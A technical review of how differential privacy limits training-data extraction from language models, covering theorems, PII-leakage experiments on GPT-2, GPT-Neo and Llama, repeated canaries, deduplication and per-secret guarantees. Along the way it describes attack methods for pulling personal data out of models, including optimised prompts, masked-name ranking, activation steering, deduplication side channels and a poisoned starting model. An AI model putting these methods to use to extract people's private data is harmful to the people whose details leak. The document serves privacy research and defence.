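An attacker who sets the cut-off to the correct token's rank must already know something about that token. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that no real attacker could do this and that the estimate is deliberately pessimistic. The effect is large for random numbers. Suppose a model has learned nothing about a sixteen-digit card number, each digit is one token, and the ten digits fill the first ten ranks in an arbitrary order. The average of log₂ r is then 2.18 bits per digit, so b ≈ 35 for a typical number, although the number has 53 bits. The hints about rank supply the other 18 bits, none of which leaked from the training data.

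The estimate can also be too optimistic, because it measures ranks only after the text that originally preceded the run. It covers every choice of temperature and cut-off for that prompt, but a different prompt might make the run easier to extract. Liu and colleagues tested other prompts on 200 Enron runs, and even a search that refined each prompt over 72 steps hardly improved on the original text. The estimate would still miss a leak like the one Che and colleagues created with a reserved trigger phrase, unless the protected text included the trigger.

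Taken literally, the definition has the opposite problem. An attacker could type the protected sentence into the prompt and ask the model to repeat it, and a capable model would repeat it even if it had never trained on it. Liu and colleagues use such requests as a separate baseline for the other results.

### Extraction after private training

Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2 on the Enron e-mails with DP-SGD at several values of ε, and measured what share of 50-token and 10-token sequences could be extracted. Private training lowered this share, but reducing ε did not lower it by several orders of magnitude, and the gain was especially limited for the 10-token sequences. They attribute the limited gain to the gap between distinguishing and extraction in their first theorem.

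The guarantee implies such a floor. As ε shrinks, p₁ approaches p₀, which may be high for a ten-token sign-off. Liu and colleagues found that, in their models without differential privacy, training e-mails were generally only a little easier to extract than unseen ones, and some unseen text was very easy to extract. If the same holds after private training, most of the remaining extraction comes from predictable language. Comparing training e-mails with unseen ones at each ε would show how much of the extraction comes from this source.

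Noor and colleagues saw no extraction at ε = 5, but their attacker had to generate a particular e-mail address or phone number without any hint about the correct tokens. The rank-based measure instead counts ordinary phrases and assumes ideal decoding.

Liu and colleagues cite *PreCurious* (2024) as a case where a private model emits training text even under a strict budget. The attacker supplies the starting model, having first trained it on other text from the same field, such as e-mails or medical abstracts, so that the victim's fine-tuning memorises more. A guarantee for the fine-tuning step takes that starting model as given, so p₀ already includes anything the attacker taught it.

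#### A string emitted half the time

In *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation*, Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani (2026) measured a sharp separation under a different guarantee, PAC privacy, which limits how much information the output contains about a secret drawn from a known distribution. They built 128 versions of GPT-2-small from overlapping halves of a private corpus, with each record used in exactly 64 versions, and chose one version at random as the real one. At each step, all the versions propose a next token, and noise hides which proposal came from the real version.

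They then forced the 64 versions containing a certain record to propose its canary token. Without noise, it was obvious whether the real version contained the record. At the strictest setting they tested, the system emitted the canary 48.9–51.3% of the time when the real version contained the record and 50.6–51.2% when it did not. An observer therefore learned practically nothing about membership, but still saw the canary about half the time.

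This does not show that differential privacy would allow the same thing. When the real version lacks the record, 64 other versions still contain it, and their proposals keep the canary among the candidates. Differential privacy for the corpus compares this case with one where the record is removed from all 128 versions. If the canary would then hardly ever appear, a rate of 50% violates differential privacy at any small ε.

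### The reply from the extraction threshold

Che and colleagues respond to the first theorem with their limit on extraction, 1 − f(κ). If an attack on a private model succeeds more often than the limit allows for a given baseline κ, the true baseline must be higher than κ. Therefore, in every example that fits their game, a secret that can be extracted from a private model has min-entropy below the threshold.

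At ε = 8 and δ = 0, an attack can succeed more than half the time only if κ is above about one in 6,000. κ is far above this threshold for a famous speech and far below it for a random card number. This argument restates the limit, so it covers every counterexample, including those nobody has found yet.

A high κ allows extraction but does not cause it. When Che and colleagues tested Pythia-410m at ε = 4, guessing from the prior alone reproduced 32.1% of the canaries below the 9.09-bit threshold and none of the 39 above it. The private model yielded no canaries from either group. An attack that reproduced a third of the canaries below the threshold would have done only about as well as guessing without the model.

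The reply does not affect the second theorem, as Che and colleagues acknowledge. They never claim that a model must be differentially private for a secret to be safe.

#### How the two games differ

The reply applies to an example from Liu and colleagues only if that example also fits the game of Che and colleagues, and the rules differ in several ways:

| | Liu and colleagues | Che and colleagues |
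|---|---|---|
| Limit on the attacker | 2^b expected queries | Any number of prompts, m final guesses |
| Success | The model emits a protected run, in any context | The secret is on the final list |
| Knowledge when choosing prompts and settings | The worst case uses the protected text itself | The opening and other background, but not the secret |
| Baseline | None | κ, the chance of guessing without the model |
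| Object | One model and its interface | A training procedure, averaged over runs and possible secrets |

Che and colleagues consider their attacker stronger because it can send unlimited prompts. They add that a text that may appear in any context is at least as easy to emit by chance as one that must follow a fixed opening, so the examples of Liu and colleagues should be even easier to guess.

The attacker in Liu and colleagues, however, knows more about the secret. Differential privacy still limits p₁/p₀ for an attack that uses the secret to choose its prompts or settings, since the definition holds for every fixed attack. But p₀ is then the probability that this attack succeeds on a model trained without the record, and the secret's min-entropy no longer limits it. If the attacker types the card number and asks the model to repeat it, p₀ is close to 1 even for a number with 53 bits of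 min-entropy. If the attacker knows only the ranks, p₀ for the untrained digits is around 2⁻³⁵. The threshold protects hard-to-guess secrets from people who do not know them, and a high rank-based score for such a secret does not contradict this.

### Private facts and protected text

The remaining disagreement is about whether to subtract the baseline. Che and colleagues consider it desirable for a memorisation measure to give a score of zero to text that any procedure could produce without the data. Counting emissions doesn't meet this criterion because it includes such text. For Liu and colleagues, including it is the purpose of the measure, because copying a famous book isn't permissible just because the book is easy to predict.

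How much an attacker learns from a model's output depends on how easily they could have guessed it without the model. If a bank's assistant prints 123456789 when asked for a customer's password, an attacker who would have tried that password first has learned little. A correct sixteen-digit card number gives away much more, because the attacker had almost no chance of guessing it. Differential privacy limits how much the model improves the attacker's chances, and when those chances start near zero, as with the card number, it also limits the total risk.

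When the concern is reproduction of a protected text, p₁ is the relevant quantity and (l, b)-inextractability is a better fit. This can also be true of facts that are public in one place and harmful in another, such as a phone number from an old notice that a chatbot repeats to a stranger. Developers can lower p₁ directly, whatever its source. Liu and colleagues tested a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had been instruction-tuned and further trained not to reproduce text verbatim. The share of book passages extractable at b = 32 fell from 20% to 0.4%, and to 0.03% when the interface was also restricted. These results were measured on particular models with particular prompts, and they do not prove protection against future attacks.

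The baseline matters for some copyright questions. Che and colleagues point to a proposed standard called near access-freeness, which compares a model's output with that of a model that had no access to the work. That comparison is suited to judging whether a model copied from a particular source. But a publisher who wants the passage to stop appearing needs a limit on p₁, even if the model would have produced it without the publisher's copy.

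## Names, e-mail addresses and phone numbers in privately fine-tuned GPT-2

Real personal data is usually easier to guess than a random card number but harder to guess than a famous speech. It also tends to recur, since people sign many e-mails with the same name and phone number. In *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023) measured how much personal data an attacker could extract from GPT-2 after private fine-tuning.

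The experiments used three collections of text: cases from the European Court of Human Rights, Enron e-mails, and Yelp reviews of health services such as dentists and psychologists. A record was one numbered fact from a court case, one e-mail or one review. GPT-2 models of several sizes were fine-tuned on each collection, both in the ordinary way and with DP-SGD at ε = 8 and δ = 1/N, where N is the number of records. This δ is higher than is usually recommended.

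### Three attackers

The first attacker, who knows nothing about the training data, generates 15,000 texts of 256 tokens each from an empty prompt and collects the names in them with an automatic tagger. Recall is the share of distinct names in the training data that the attacker collects. Precision is the share of collected names that occur in the training data.

The second attacker has a training sentence with a name blanked out, such as "In May 2022, ___ had chemotherapy", and wants the name. The attacker first uses a public model to fill any other blanks in the sentence, then has the fine-tuned model continue the text before the blank many times, which yields 64 candidate names. The attacker inserts each candidate into the sentence and guesses the one that makes the whole sentence most probable. An older attack used only the words before the blank and recovered 5.81% of the names in court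 cases from GPT-2-Large (774 million parameters). Using the words after the blank as well raised this to 18.27%.

The third attacker also has a list of candidates that includes the right name, and ranks them in the same way. The results for GPT-2-Large, with ordinary fine-tuning first and private fine-tuning second, were:

| Attack | Court cases | Enron e-mails | Health reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
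| Free extraction (recall) | 22.96% → 2.98% | 7.23% → 2.31% | 13.63% → 6.51% |
| Filling in a masked name | 18.27% → 0.55% | 12.68% → 0.55% | 1.69% → 0.35% |
| Choosing among 100 candidates | 70.11% → 8.32% | 50.50% → 3.78% | 28.31% → 4.29% |
| Choosing among 500 candidates | 51.03% → 3.71% | 34.14% → 1.92% | 15.55% → 1.86% |

Private training made every attack less successful, but the third attacker still did much better than chance (1% for 100 candidates and 0.2% for 500). The candidate list removes most of the difficulty, because a choice among 100 equally likely names has only 6.6 bits of entropy, while a secret needs about 18 bits at ε = 8 to keep the risk from one guess at 1%. The second attacker has to find the name first and often fails. In the Enron tests, the attack picked the right name about 70% of the time when that name was among the candidates, but the name was often missing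 from the list.

A recall of 2.98% corresponds to about 480 of the 16,133 distinct names in the court cases. An attacker would have trouble using them, because precision fell from about 30% to 3%, leaving some 33 wrong names for every genuine one. Recall without differential privacy rose with model size, from 9% for the smallest GPT-2 to 23% for GPT-2-Large, but with it stayed at about 3% for all three sizes tested.

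Noise and clipping may not account for the whole difference between the ordinary and private models. Lukas and colleagues trained the private models for four passes over the data and the ordinary ones until they stopped improving on held-out text. *Decomposing Memorization Reduction in Privacy-Preserving Fine-Tuning of SLMs for CSIRTs* (2026) reports that, in tests on small language models for computer-security teams, training for one-eighth as many steps explained most of the drop in memorisation usually credited to DP-SGD in such comparisons.

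### E-mail addresses leaked and phone numbers did not

The private models produced real e-mail addresses from the Enron e-mails but never a real phone number. Both have about the same number of tokens, so length alone cannot explain the difference. Lukas and colleagues note that an address usually resembles its owner's name.

Suppose a company forms every address from the employee's first name, a dot, the last name and the company's domain. A model can learn this rule from thousands of e-mails even under differential privacy, because no single e-mail has much influence on it. Once the model has written a name, the matching address adds almost no bits. The last digits of a phone number do not follow from the owner's name, so the model can learn them only from records that contain the number.

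If the finding of no phone numbers comes from the same 15,000 texts, the true rate could still be as high as one real phone number in every 5,000 texts, at 95% confidence.

Only ordinary models leaked names and other details that were many tokens long. Between three and six tokens, private models leaked about a tenth as many items. This fits the theory, since longer items tend to be harder to guess. Leakage of court case numbers and organisation names fell less steeply, from 14.1% to 2.8% and from 16.3% to 4.1% respectively.

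### One person in many records

Lukas and colleagues saw some details that occurred only once in the training data leak from the ordinary models, but never from the private ones. Among repeated details, those that occurred twice as often leaked about twice as often.

The guarantee covers each record separately, even when several records mention the same person. On average, each name occurred 4.7 times in the court data and 11.7 times in the Enron data. The numbered facts of a court case are separate records, so an applicant's name can appear in several records from the same case. The name is then covered only by group privacy, which is too weak at ε = 8 to protect it.

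Lukas and colleagues distinguish between the person who contributed a text and the person it is about. If several coworkers e-mail each other about Jane Doe's cancer, differential privacy can hide whether any one of their e-mails was in the training data, but the model can still reveal the diagnosis.

They measured their membership test on the court data by AUC, the chance that the test scores a random training sentence higher than a random unseen one. The AUC was 0.96 for the ordinary model and 0.5, no better than chance, for the private one, yet the third attacker still chose the right name eight times as often as chance. The theory for random secrets predicts the opposite order for a random card number, with membership exposed long before the number. Repetition could explain the reversal, because a membership test measures traces of one sentence, while every record that mentions a person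 helps the name attack.

A stronger membership test might have done better, however. In *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the open model Pythia-1B on Enron e-mails at ε = 8. Their attack, which compares the model with a second one trained the same way on other e-mails, had an average AUC of 0.77 across four fine-tuning methods.

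Repetition and guessability are also hard to separate in real data. A first name that occurs in hundreds of e-mails is probably common elsewhere too, so a model might produce it often without having memorised any of those e-mails.

Lukas and colleagues also tried removing names before training, which is called scrubbing. This reduced free extraction from the court data to 0% and success at choosing among 100 candidates to chance, but the membership test still reached an AUC of 0.82. The extraction figure may be too favourable because the same tagger was used to remove the names and later to detect them in the output, so it could miss the same name both times. Combining scrubbing with private training stopped all the attacks but made the model less accurate, with a perplexity of 16, compared with 14 for private training alone and 9 with neither.

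### Subtracting what public GPT-2 already produced

A model can output a famous person's name even if the name isn't in the private data. The prompt can also give the answer away, as in "Hello ___, I like your homepage johndoe.com". Lukas and colleagues wanted to count only what fine-tuning had added. For free extraction, they generated 50,000 texts (about 13 million tokens) with the public GPT-2 and ignored every name that appeared in them. For the other two attacks, they left out the cases the public model already got right.

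This sometimes removes too little. The sample from the public model was only about three times as large as the attacker's sample of four million tokens. Suppose the public model produces a certain name once in 15 million tokens on average, and fine-tuning does not change that rate. The name then has about a one in ten chance of being missing from the public model's sample but present in the attacker's, where it counts as a leak.

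The choice of comparison model probably matters more. As in the Enron comparison by Liu and colleagues, public GPT-2 was not trained on any of the other records, so using it probably underestimates p₀. A model fine-tuned on court cases learns which kinds of surnames occur there and will sometimes produce a real one by luck. Counting how often it produces names that occur only in held-out cases would show how common such matches are.

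The third attack has a similar problem because it leaves out the cases that public GPT-2 got right, which makes the public model's success rate on the remaining cases zero by construction. When two candidates are nearly tied, almost any further training can change which one ranks first, so a fine-tuned model will get some of these cases right even if it has memorised nothing. Part of the 8.32% may come from this.

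In other cases the subtraction removes too much. Lukas and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that Barack Obama has Alzheimer's disease, where the name is public but the diagnosis would be sensitive. The subtraction also excludes unknown people who share a film star's name. Since an attacker can use the easy cases too, the overall success rate may be higher than the rate in the table.

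### Stronger attacks on GPT-Neo

In *Private Investigator*, Keum, Shin and colleagues (2025) looked for prompts that extract personal data better than an empty prompt does. They tried every token in the vocabulary as a one-token prompt on a substitute model whose training data they knew, and selected twenty that produced many real details in varied contexts. They then used these prompts on the target model, favouring those whose output looked most like memorised text.

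The attack found up to 2,513 e-mail addresses in GPT-Neo, an open model with 125 million parameters, when it was fine-tuned on Enron e-mails without differential privacy, compared with 1,393 using an empty prompt. With private training, the attack recovered far less, but still found 772 personal details. On a second collection, TREC, made up of e-mails from World Wide Web Consortium mailing lists, the private model leaked no address longer than ten tokens.

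Marchyok, Coalson and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Universal Activation Directions for PII Leakage in Language Models*, a partly overlapping team, repeated the comparison at ε = 8. They generated 200,000 texts per attack. Here is how many distinct training items plain sampling produced, again with ordinary fine-tuning first:

| Type of data | TREC | Enron |
|---|---|---|
| E-mail addresses | 716 → 25 | 2,428 → 91 |
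| Phone numbers | 135 → 0 | 1,957 → 568 |
| Names | 4,017 → 3,376 | 21,651 → 7,046 |

The TREC results fit the earlier pattern. The private model revealed no phone numbers and only a few e-mail addresses, but it still revealed most of the names. More elaborate attacks made little difference for phone numbers and addresses. The optimised prompts found 38 addresses and one phone number. Marchyok and colleagues' method, which adds a learned vector to the model's internal activations to make personal data more likely, found 29 addresses and no phone numbers with plain sampling.

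The 568 phone numbers from Enron do not fit the result of Lukas and colleagues, who found none with GPT-2. The 568 are about 3% of the 19,228 distinct numbers in the training e-mails. The larger sample does not explain the difference, since 15,000 texts would still have contained about 43 numbers at the same rate.

A likely reason is that GPT-Neo had already been trained on Enron e-mails. Marek and colleagues explain that its developers pretrained it on the Pile, a public collection that includes them. Private fine-tuning does not protect data that the starting model has already memorised. Lukas and colleagues subtracted what the public model produced, but Marchyok and colleagues do not describe doing so.

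Company phone numbers may also be easier to guess than they look, because colleagues in one building often share the first six digits of a ten-digit number. If a company uses 3,000 of the 10,000 numbers that start with the same six digits, a model that has learned those digits and picks the last four at random produces one of the company's numbers 30% of the time. Members of an international mailing list don't share a prefix in this way, which would fit the zero for TREC. Sampling from GPT-Neo before fine-tuning would help distinguish the two explanations.

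Planted e-mail addresses and phone numbers avoid both problems, and Noor and colleagues extracted none of theirs at ε = 5.

### Names in hospital records

Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, ran the missing comparison with the untouched model. They fine-tuned Llama 3 models on German hospital discharge summaries, which are not public, to write follow-up plans. The attacker had the 50 tokens that came before a name in a record, and in a stronger version also the name's first letter. These are the numbers of names that greedy decoding completed correctly in the stronger version:

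| Model size | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | Private fine-tuning, ε = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 25 | 91 | 30 |
| 3 billion | 40 | 57 | 23 |
| 8 billion | 83 | 48 | 50 |

Szep and colleagues conclude that differential privacy protects the larger models less well, but the first column suggests instead that larger models are better at guessing names from context. The private 8-billion-parameter model completed 50 names, but the same model had completed 83 before it was trained on any of the records. None of the private models did much better than the same model before fine-tuning.

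The counts are small and vary from run to run. Over several runs of the smallest model, ordinary fine-tuning gave an average of 46 names and private fine-tuning gave 27. The 91 in the table for ordinary fine-tuning was therefore unusually high. The private models sometimes produced repetitive text, which may have lowered their counts.

A larger test on synthetic financial documents gave a similar result. With the smallest model and without the first-letter hint, the attack completed 3,402 names before fine-tuning, 3,601 after ordinary fine-tuning and 3,563 after private fine-tuning at ε = 6. Because the attack completed thousands of names before fine-tuning, it could still have done so even if private training had prevented all memorisation.

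## Secrets that occur in many records

Names in the Enron e-mails occurred almost twelve times on average, so a privacy guarantee for single e-mails gave them little protection. Random secrets such as card numbers can also recur, for example when a bank customer types one in two chats or an agent copies it into a case note.

### The limit for k copies

When k records contain the secret, group privacy puts kε in place of ε. The threshold of Che and colleagues for keeping the risk at or below τ in m guesses then becomes

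H ≥ kε × log₂(e) + log₂(m/τ)

At ε = 8, each extra copy adds 11.5 bits to the requirement. A random sixteen-digit number has 53.15 bits, and these are the limits for one guess at it:

| Copies | Bits needed for 1% risk (δ = 0) | Limit, ε = 8 and δ = 0 | Limit, ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁶ | Limit, known Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.2 | 3 × 10⁻¹³ | 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁻¹² |
| 2 | 29.7 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.003 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
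| 3 | 41.3 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.9997 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 4 | 52.8 | 0.008 | above 0.9999 | 0.002 |
| 5 | 64.4 | 0.9997 | above 0.9999 | 0.07 |

With δ = 0, the number meets the 1% threshold when it appears in four records but not when it appears in five. Another factor of 2,981 for the fifth copy would take the limit past 1, so only the much weaker limit on how rarely the attack can fail still applies.

With a positive δ, the protection ends at fewer copies. Each further copy multiplies the existing δ terms by e^ε and adds another δ, so the total for k copies is δ(e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1). For δ = 10⁻⁶, this is 0.003 with two copies and 8.9 with three. Che and colleagues use this sum for their Pythia experiment. The looser formula k × e^(kε) × δ already exceeds 1 with two copies.

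A developer who knows the noise level can recover most of the loss. The last column is for a run that uses every record in every step, with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁶. In such a run, k copies can shift the gradient sum k times as far as one copy can, so μ rises from 1.35 to 1.35k.

Most training runs draw random batches, so several copies of a secret rarely land in the same one. Ganesh (2024), in *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling*, computes the exact guarantee for a group of records under this kind of sampling. If each record enters a batch with probability q, the number of copies in the batch follows a binomial distribution. In the worst case, the gradient sum shifts by that number times the clipping norm.

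Ganesh's example has 2,000 steps, q = 0.01 and δ = 10⁻⁶. The ε for a group of k records stayed close to k times the ε for one record, even at values around 50, while the ε from the usual conversion grew exponentially. At σ = 1, the TensorFlow Privacy library returned an infinite ε for groups of nine or more. Exact accounting avoids these problems, but it can't bring the group's ε below k times the single-record value at the same δ. The analysis assumes an attacker who sees every update, and Ganesh conjectures that hiding the intermediate updates would help little, if at all, for models such as neural networks.

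### A separate limit on memorisation scores

Researchers often measure the effect of repetition with a memorisation score instead of an attack. The Pythia experiment used counterfactual memorisation, which is how much training on a text changes that text's score. The score runs from 0 to 1.

For one copy and δ = 0, Che and colleagues prove that this difference is at most tanh(ε/2). Replacing ε with kε gives tanh(kε/2) for k copies, but no procedure can reach that value when k is 2 or more. The exact maximum is

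- 1 − e^(−kε/2) for even k
- 1 − 2e^(−(k−1)ε/2)/(e^ε + 1) for odd k

For two copies at ε = 1, the exact maximum is 0.632, compared with 0.762 from the usual group bound.

The usual bound is too high because it ignores the data set with one copy. For a gain of 0.762, the average score would have to rise from 0.119 with no copies to 0.881 with two. But the first copy can multiply the score by at most e, which raises it to 0.324, and the second can divide the remaining distance to 1 by at most e, which raises it to 0.751. The largest possible gain is 0.632. For example, the score can rise from 0.1 to 0.272 with one copy and to 0.732 with two. A procedure that releases a noisy count of the copies achieves this maximum, and Che and colleagues measured a gain of 0.631 when they simulated it.

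This constant limits memorisation scores, not extraction. For the card number at ε = 1, two copies can raise a memorisation score by 0.632, but they can raise the chance of extraction to at most 7 × 10⁻¹⁶. Conversely, extraction can succeed without any change in the scores. Che and colleagues put an unchanged model behind a lookup table that answered a trigger phrase with the secret. Extraction always succeeded, while the model's scores on the original document stayed the same.

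### E-mail addresses and phone numbers repeated up to fifty times

Noor and colleagues tested how much repeated secrets leak in practice by fine-tuning four models of one to two billion parameters: LLaMA-3.2-1B, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-3-1B and VaultGemma-1B. VaultGemma's developers had already used differential privacy in pretraining. The fine-tuning data contained 75,000 examples of three tasks: sorting news stories by topic, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and listing the personal details in a text.

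The researchers added 800 canaries, each an e-mail address or phone number with the text that came before it. Each canary occurred 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 times, for a total of 8,450 extra examples. They trained each model for three passes over the data under three conditions: ordinary training, clipping without noise, and DP-SGD at ε = 5 and δ = 10⁻⁵. They ran every condition with three random seeds and the same learning rate. They used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original parameters unchanged.

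The attacker knew the text before the secret and succeeded if the model's output contained the secret. These are the success rates with greedy decoding, for ordinary training first and clipping alone second:

| Model | 5 copies | 10 copies | 20 copies | 50 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 16% → 0% | 64% → 2% | 95% → 39% | 100% → 100% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 47% → 5% | 88% → 41% | 94% → 93% | 100% → 100% |
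| Gemma-3-1B | 0% → 0% | 1% → 0.3% | 8% → 6% | 62% → 83% |
| VaultGemma-1B | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 6% → 0.3% | 46% → 45% |

With DP-SGD, all 9,600 attempts failed. Drawing ten random samples per canary instead of using greedy decoding also recovered nothing.

With a single copy, even ordinary training leaked less than 1% of the canaries, so we can learn little from the private result about secrets that occur once. The number of copies needed for extraction also varied widely between models. With ten copies, most canaries could be extracted from LLaMA and Gemma-2, but almost none from the other two models.

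Each group contained different canaries, so some groups might have been easier to extract for reasons other than frequency. Noor and colleagues checked this by training Gemma-2 on the same 50 canaries at different frequencies. The success rate rose from 0% with one copy to 36% with five, 90% with ten and 98% with fifty.

Membership tests were poor at predicting which canaries would leak. In separate runs without privacy, one test distinguished training canaries from unseen ones with an AUC above 0.96 in three of the four models. In the main experiment, the same test predicted which canaries the attack later extracted with an AUC of 0.54, barely better than chance. The model's loss on a canary was a better predictor, with an AUC of 0.69.

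Private training made the models considerably worse at their tasks. Comparing clipping alone with DP-SGD isolates the effect of the noise:

| Model | News topics, accuracy | Sentence inference, accuracy | Personal details, F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 91% → 78% | 81% → 47% | 0.990 → 0.789 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% → 83% | 86% → 74% | 0.995 → 0.828 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 90% → 75% | 78% → 58% | 0.975 → 0.745 |
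| VaultGemma-1B | 89% → 48% | 64% → 32% | 0.973 → 0.634 |

The inference task has three possible answers, so VaultGemma did no better than guessing after private training.

### Why nothing leaked at fifty copies

The guarantee does not explain this result. For 50 copies at ε = 5, the group's ε is 250. A secret would need about 367 bits of randomness, as many as a random 110-digit number, to keep the risk from one guess at 1%. An e-mail address or phone number has far fewer, so all the 50-copy canaries could have leaked without violating the guarantee.

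Clipping alone can't be the reason either. It delayed extraction from LLaMA and Gemma-2, but both models still revealed every canary that occurred 50 times, and Gemma-3 revealed more with clipping than without it. The 2019 experiment with planted numbers did not show whether clipping or noise prevented extraction, but in this experiment clipping alone was not enough to protect heavily repeated secrets.

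The noise probably slowed learning in general. DP-SGD adds noise to every trainable parameter, and with ten million of them the noise in one step would be about 3,000σ times the maximum length of a clipped gradient. Noor and colleagues also used AdamW, which takes smaller steps for parameters whose gradients have recently been large. Noise makes all the gradients larger, so the part of each step that comes from the data shrinks. A canary with 50 copies is used in training about 150 times over some 3,900 steps and, unlike the worst-case record, does not push the model in the same direction each time.

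A pretraining experiment in *Hush! Protecting Secrets During Model Training* (Ganesh, McMahan and colleagues, 2025) supports the same conclusion. Even a small amount of noise greatly reduced the share of training text that the models reproduced. At noise multipliers of 0.01 and above, the text they still reproduced was mostly predictable, such as "6789" after "12345".

If noise slows all learning, the private models may have protected the canaries only because they learned too little. Noor and colleagues partly address this in separate runs, where they chose each model's training settings by its accuracy on the tasks. At ε = 5, Gemma-2 had an F1 score of 0.962 on personal details, close to the 0.995 it reached without privacy, and its inference accuracy was 79%, compared with 87%. The attack still recovered nothing with 1, 10 or 50 copies at ε = 3, 5 or 8. Poor performance therefore does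 not fully explain the result for Gemma-2.

VaultGemma's results are harder to interpret. In the main experiment, it revealed fewer than half of the 50-copy canaries even without private fine-tuning, and none that occurred ten times or fewer. The absence of revealed canaries after DP-SGD is therefore informative only at the highest frequencies, where the private model had learned very little overall. In the separate runs, VaultGemma revealed 96% of the ten-copy canaries without private fine-tuning and none with it, while its F1 score fell from 0.974 to 0.859 at ε = 5. This is better evidence that private fine-tuning helped, but the runs may have differed in training settings as well as noise.

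A stronger attack might also have succeeded. For each model, the researchers drew 2,400 random samples aimed at the 50-copy canaries. If the samples are independent, finding nothing rules out an average success rate above about one in 800 per sample, at 95% confidence. A random ten-digit phone number would appear by chance once in ten billion samples, so the canaries could have become far more likely than chance without showing up in the test. Lazy sampling would have measured these small probabilities directly.

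A model that had memorised nothing would have a mean exposure of about 1.44, and the private models in the separate runs averaged between 1.47 and 1.65. The scores hardly changed between ε = 3 and ε = 8, so the small excess may have arisen only because the planted details were slightly easier to predict than the unseen ones. However, each average covers all the canaries, so a modest rise among those with 50 copies would be hard to see.

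### Removing duplicates

Developers can reduce repetition by deduplicating the data before training. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) reports about ten times less memorisation after deduplication. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) recommends deduplication even for differentially private training, because duplicates and near-duplicates can together have a large effect on the model.

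Deduplication helps less with the most heavily repeated text. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) tested models with 1.5 billion parameters. For sequences that occurred fewer than 35 times in the original data, exact deduplication reduced the share memorised from 3.6% to 1.2%. For sequences that occurred more than about 100 times, it made no difference, probably because the filter missed some of the copies. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) describes a filter for near-duplicate documents that removed about 3% of the examples but left the most strongly memorised ones mostly unaffected.

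Many filters look for exact matches of at least 50 tokens. A card number is much shorter, so these filters leave it in place whenever the surrounding text differs.

Copies also don't have to be exact to reinforce each other. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, inserted sequences of 100 tokens into books, ten times each, and fine-tuned a model with 1.3 billion parameters on the result, without differential privacy. They measured memorisation by the AUC of a membership test:

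| Training data | AUC |
|---|---|
| One copy | 0.59 |
| Ten copies, 32 tokens changed in each repeat | 0.68 |
| Ten copies, 4 tokens changed in each repeat | 0.87 |
| Ten exact copies | 0.90 |

Four evenly spaced changes were enough to get past a filter for 50-token matches. Such near-copies are common in real data. In the Pile, almost 30% of the repeated sequences that Shilov and colleagues examined had at least one near-copy with four or fewer tokens changed. A near-copy with 10% of its content changed has 60–80% of the effect of an exact copy, according to Imperial College London's *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* (2026).

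Paraphrases may matter less than exact copies, because Shilov and de Montjoye found that memorisation depends much more on shared wording than on shared meaning. But a phone number keeps the same digits when the sentence around it is reworded. Group privacy also has to account for every record that contains the full secret, even if the rest of the text differs.

Deduplication can even invalidate the privacy guarantee. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi et al., 2023) describes an attacker who adds many texts that each closely resemble a target text but not one another. The filter removes all or nearly all of these texts as duplicates if the target is in the data, and keeps them all if it isn't. Adding or removing one record can therefore change whether many others stay in the training set, but the ε reported for DP-SGD covers a change in only one record.

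This attack reveals whether a target text was in the training data. It doesn't directly expose an unknown card number, because the attacker needs to know the target text to write the near-copies. But the limits on extraction depend on the same guarantee, so a developer can no longer rely on them for the whole process.

### More noise for every record

Another option is to choose the noise for a whole group of records from the start. *Calibrating Noise for Group Privacy in Subsampled Mechanisms* (2024) tests this on image classifiers, for groups of 8 to 64 images at ε = 4. Its method needs much less noise than the usual conversion and produces more accurate models.

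The developer still has to know the largest number of records that any secret appears in. Since ε grows roughly in proportion to the size of the group, keeping it at 8 for a secret with 50 copies means training with an ε of about 0.16 for each record. The extra noise affects all the training data, so one heavily repeated secret could determine the noise for millions of records that contain no secret.

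### Defining the guarantee for each secret

*Hush!* avoids this by making the secret the unit of protection. It is meant for organisations that train on their own data, such as a trading company that builds a coding assistant for its staff and wants to keep one team's algorithms from another. The company lists its secrets and marks all the records that contain each one. For each secret, it also sets a maximum prior probability p for any single value and a maximum acceptable probability r that an attacker identifies the true value after seeing the model.

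The guarantee covers pairs of data sets that differ only in the content of the records containing a particular secret. Fifty copies of the secret therefore count as one change, and the limit r applies to the secret as a whole.

To train under this definition, Ganesh and colleagues first calculate how much information about each secret the model is allowed to contain on average, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (the Rényi divergence of order 1). For p = 10⁻¹⁰ and r = 10⁻³, the limit is only 0.015 nats, because a low average can still include rare, large disclosures.

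The trade-off function would give a tighter limit, but numerical errors made it unusable in the experiment. For secrets that occurred in about 100 records, a total that should have been 1 came out as 20,000 or more.

The developer next gives every record a weight between 0 and 1. A linear program maximizes the sum of the weights while limiting the total weight of the records that contain each secret. Records with higher weights enter training batches more often, and a record with weight 0 never does. The developer then adds enough noise to meet the target for every secret. Because sampling already reduces the influence of a secret that appears in many records, the other records need less noise.

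Ganesh and colleagues tested the method by training a small language model on abstracts of scientific papers. They used 100,000 uncommon words as stand-ins for secrets, most of which appeared in roughly 50 to 100 abstracts. They set p to 10⁻¹⁰ for every word and drew r at random between 2 × 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³. Weighting the abstracts cut the required noise by a factor of about eight and the test loss by about 7.5%, compared with using them all equally.

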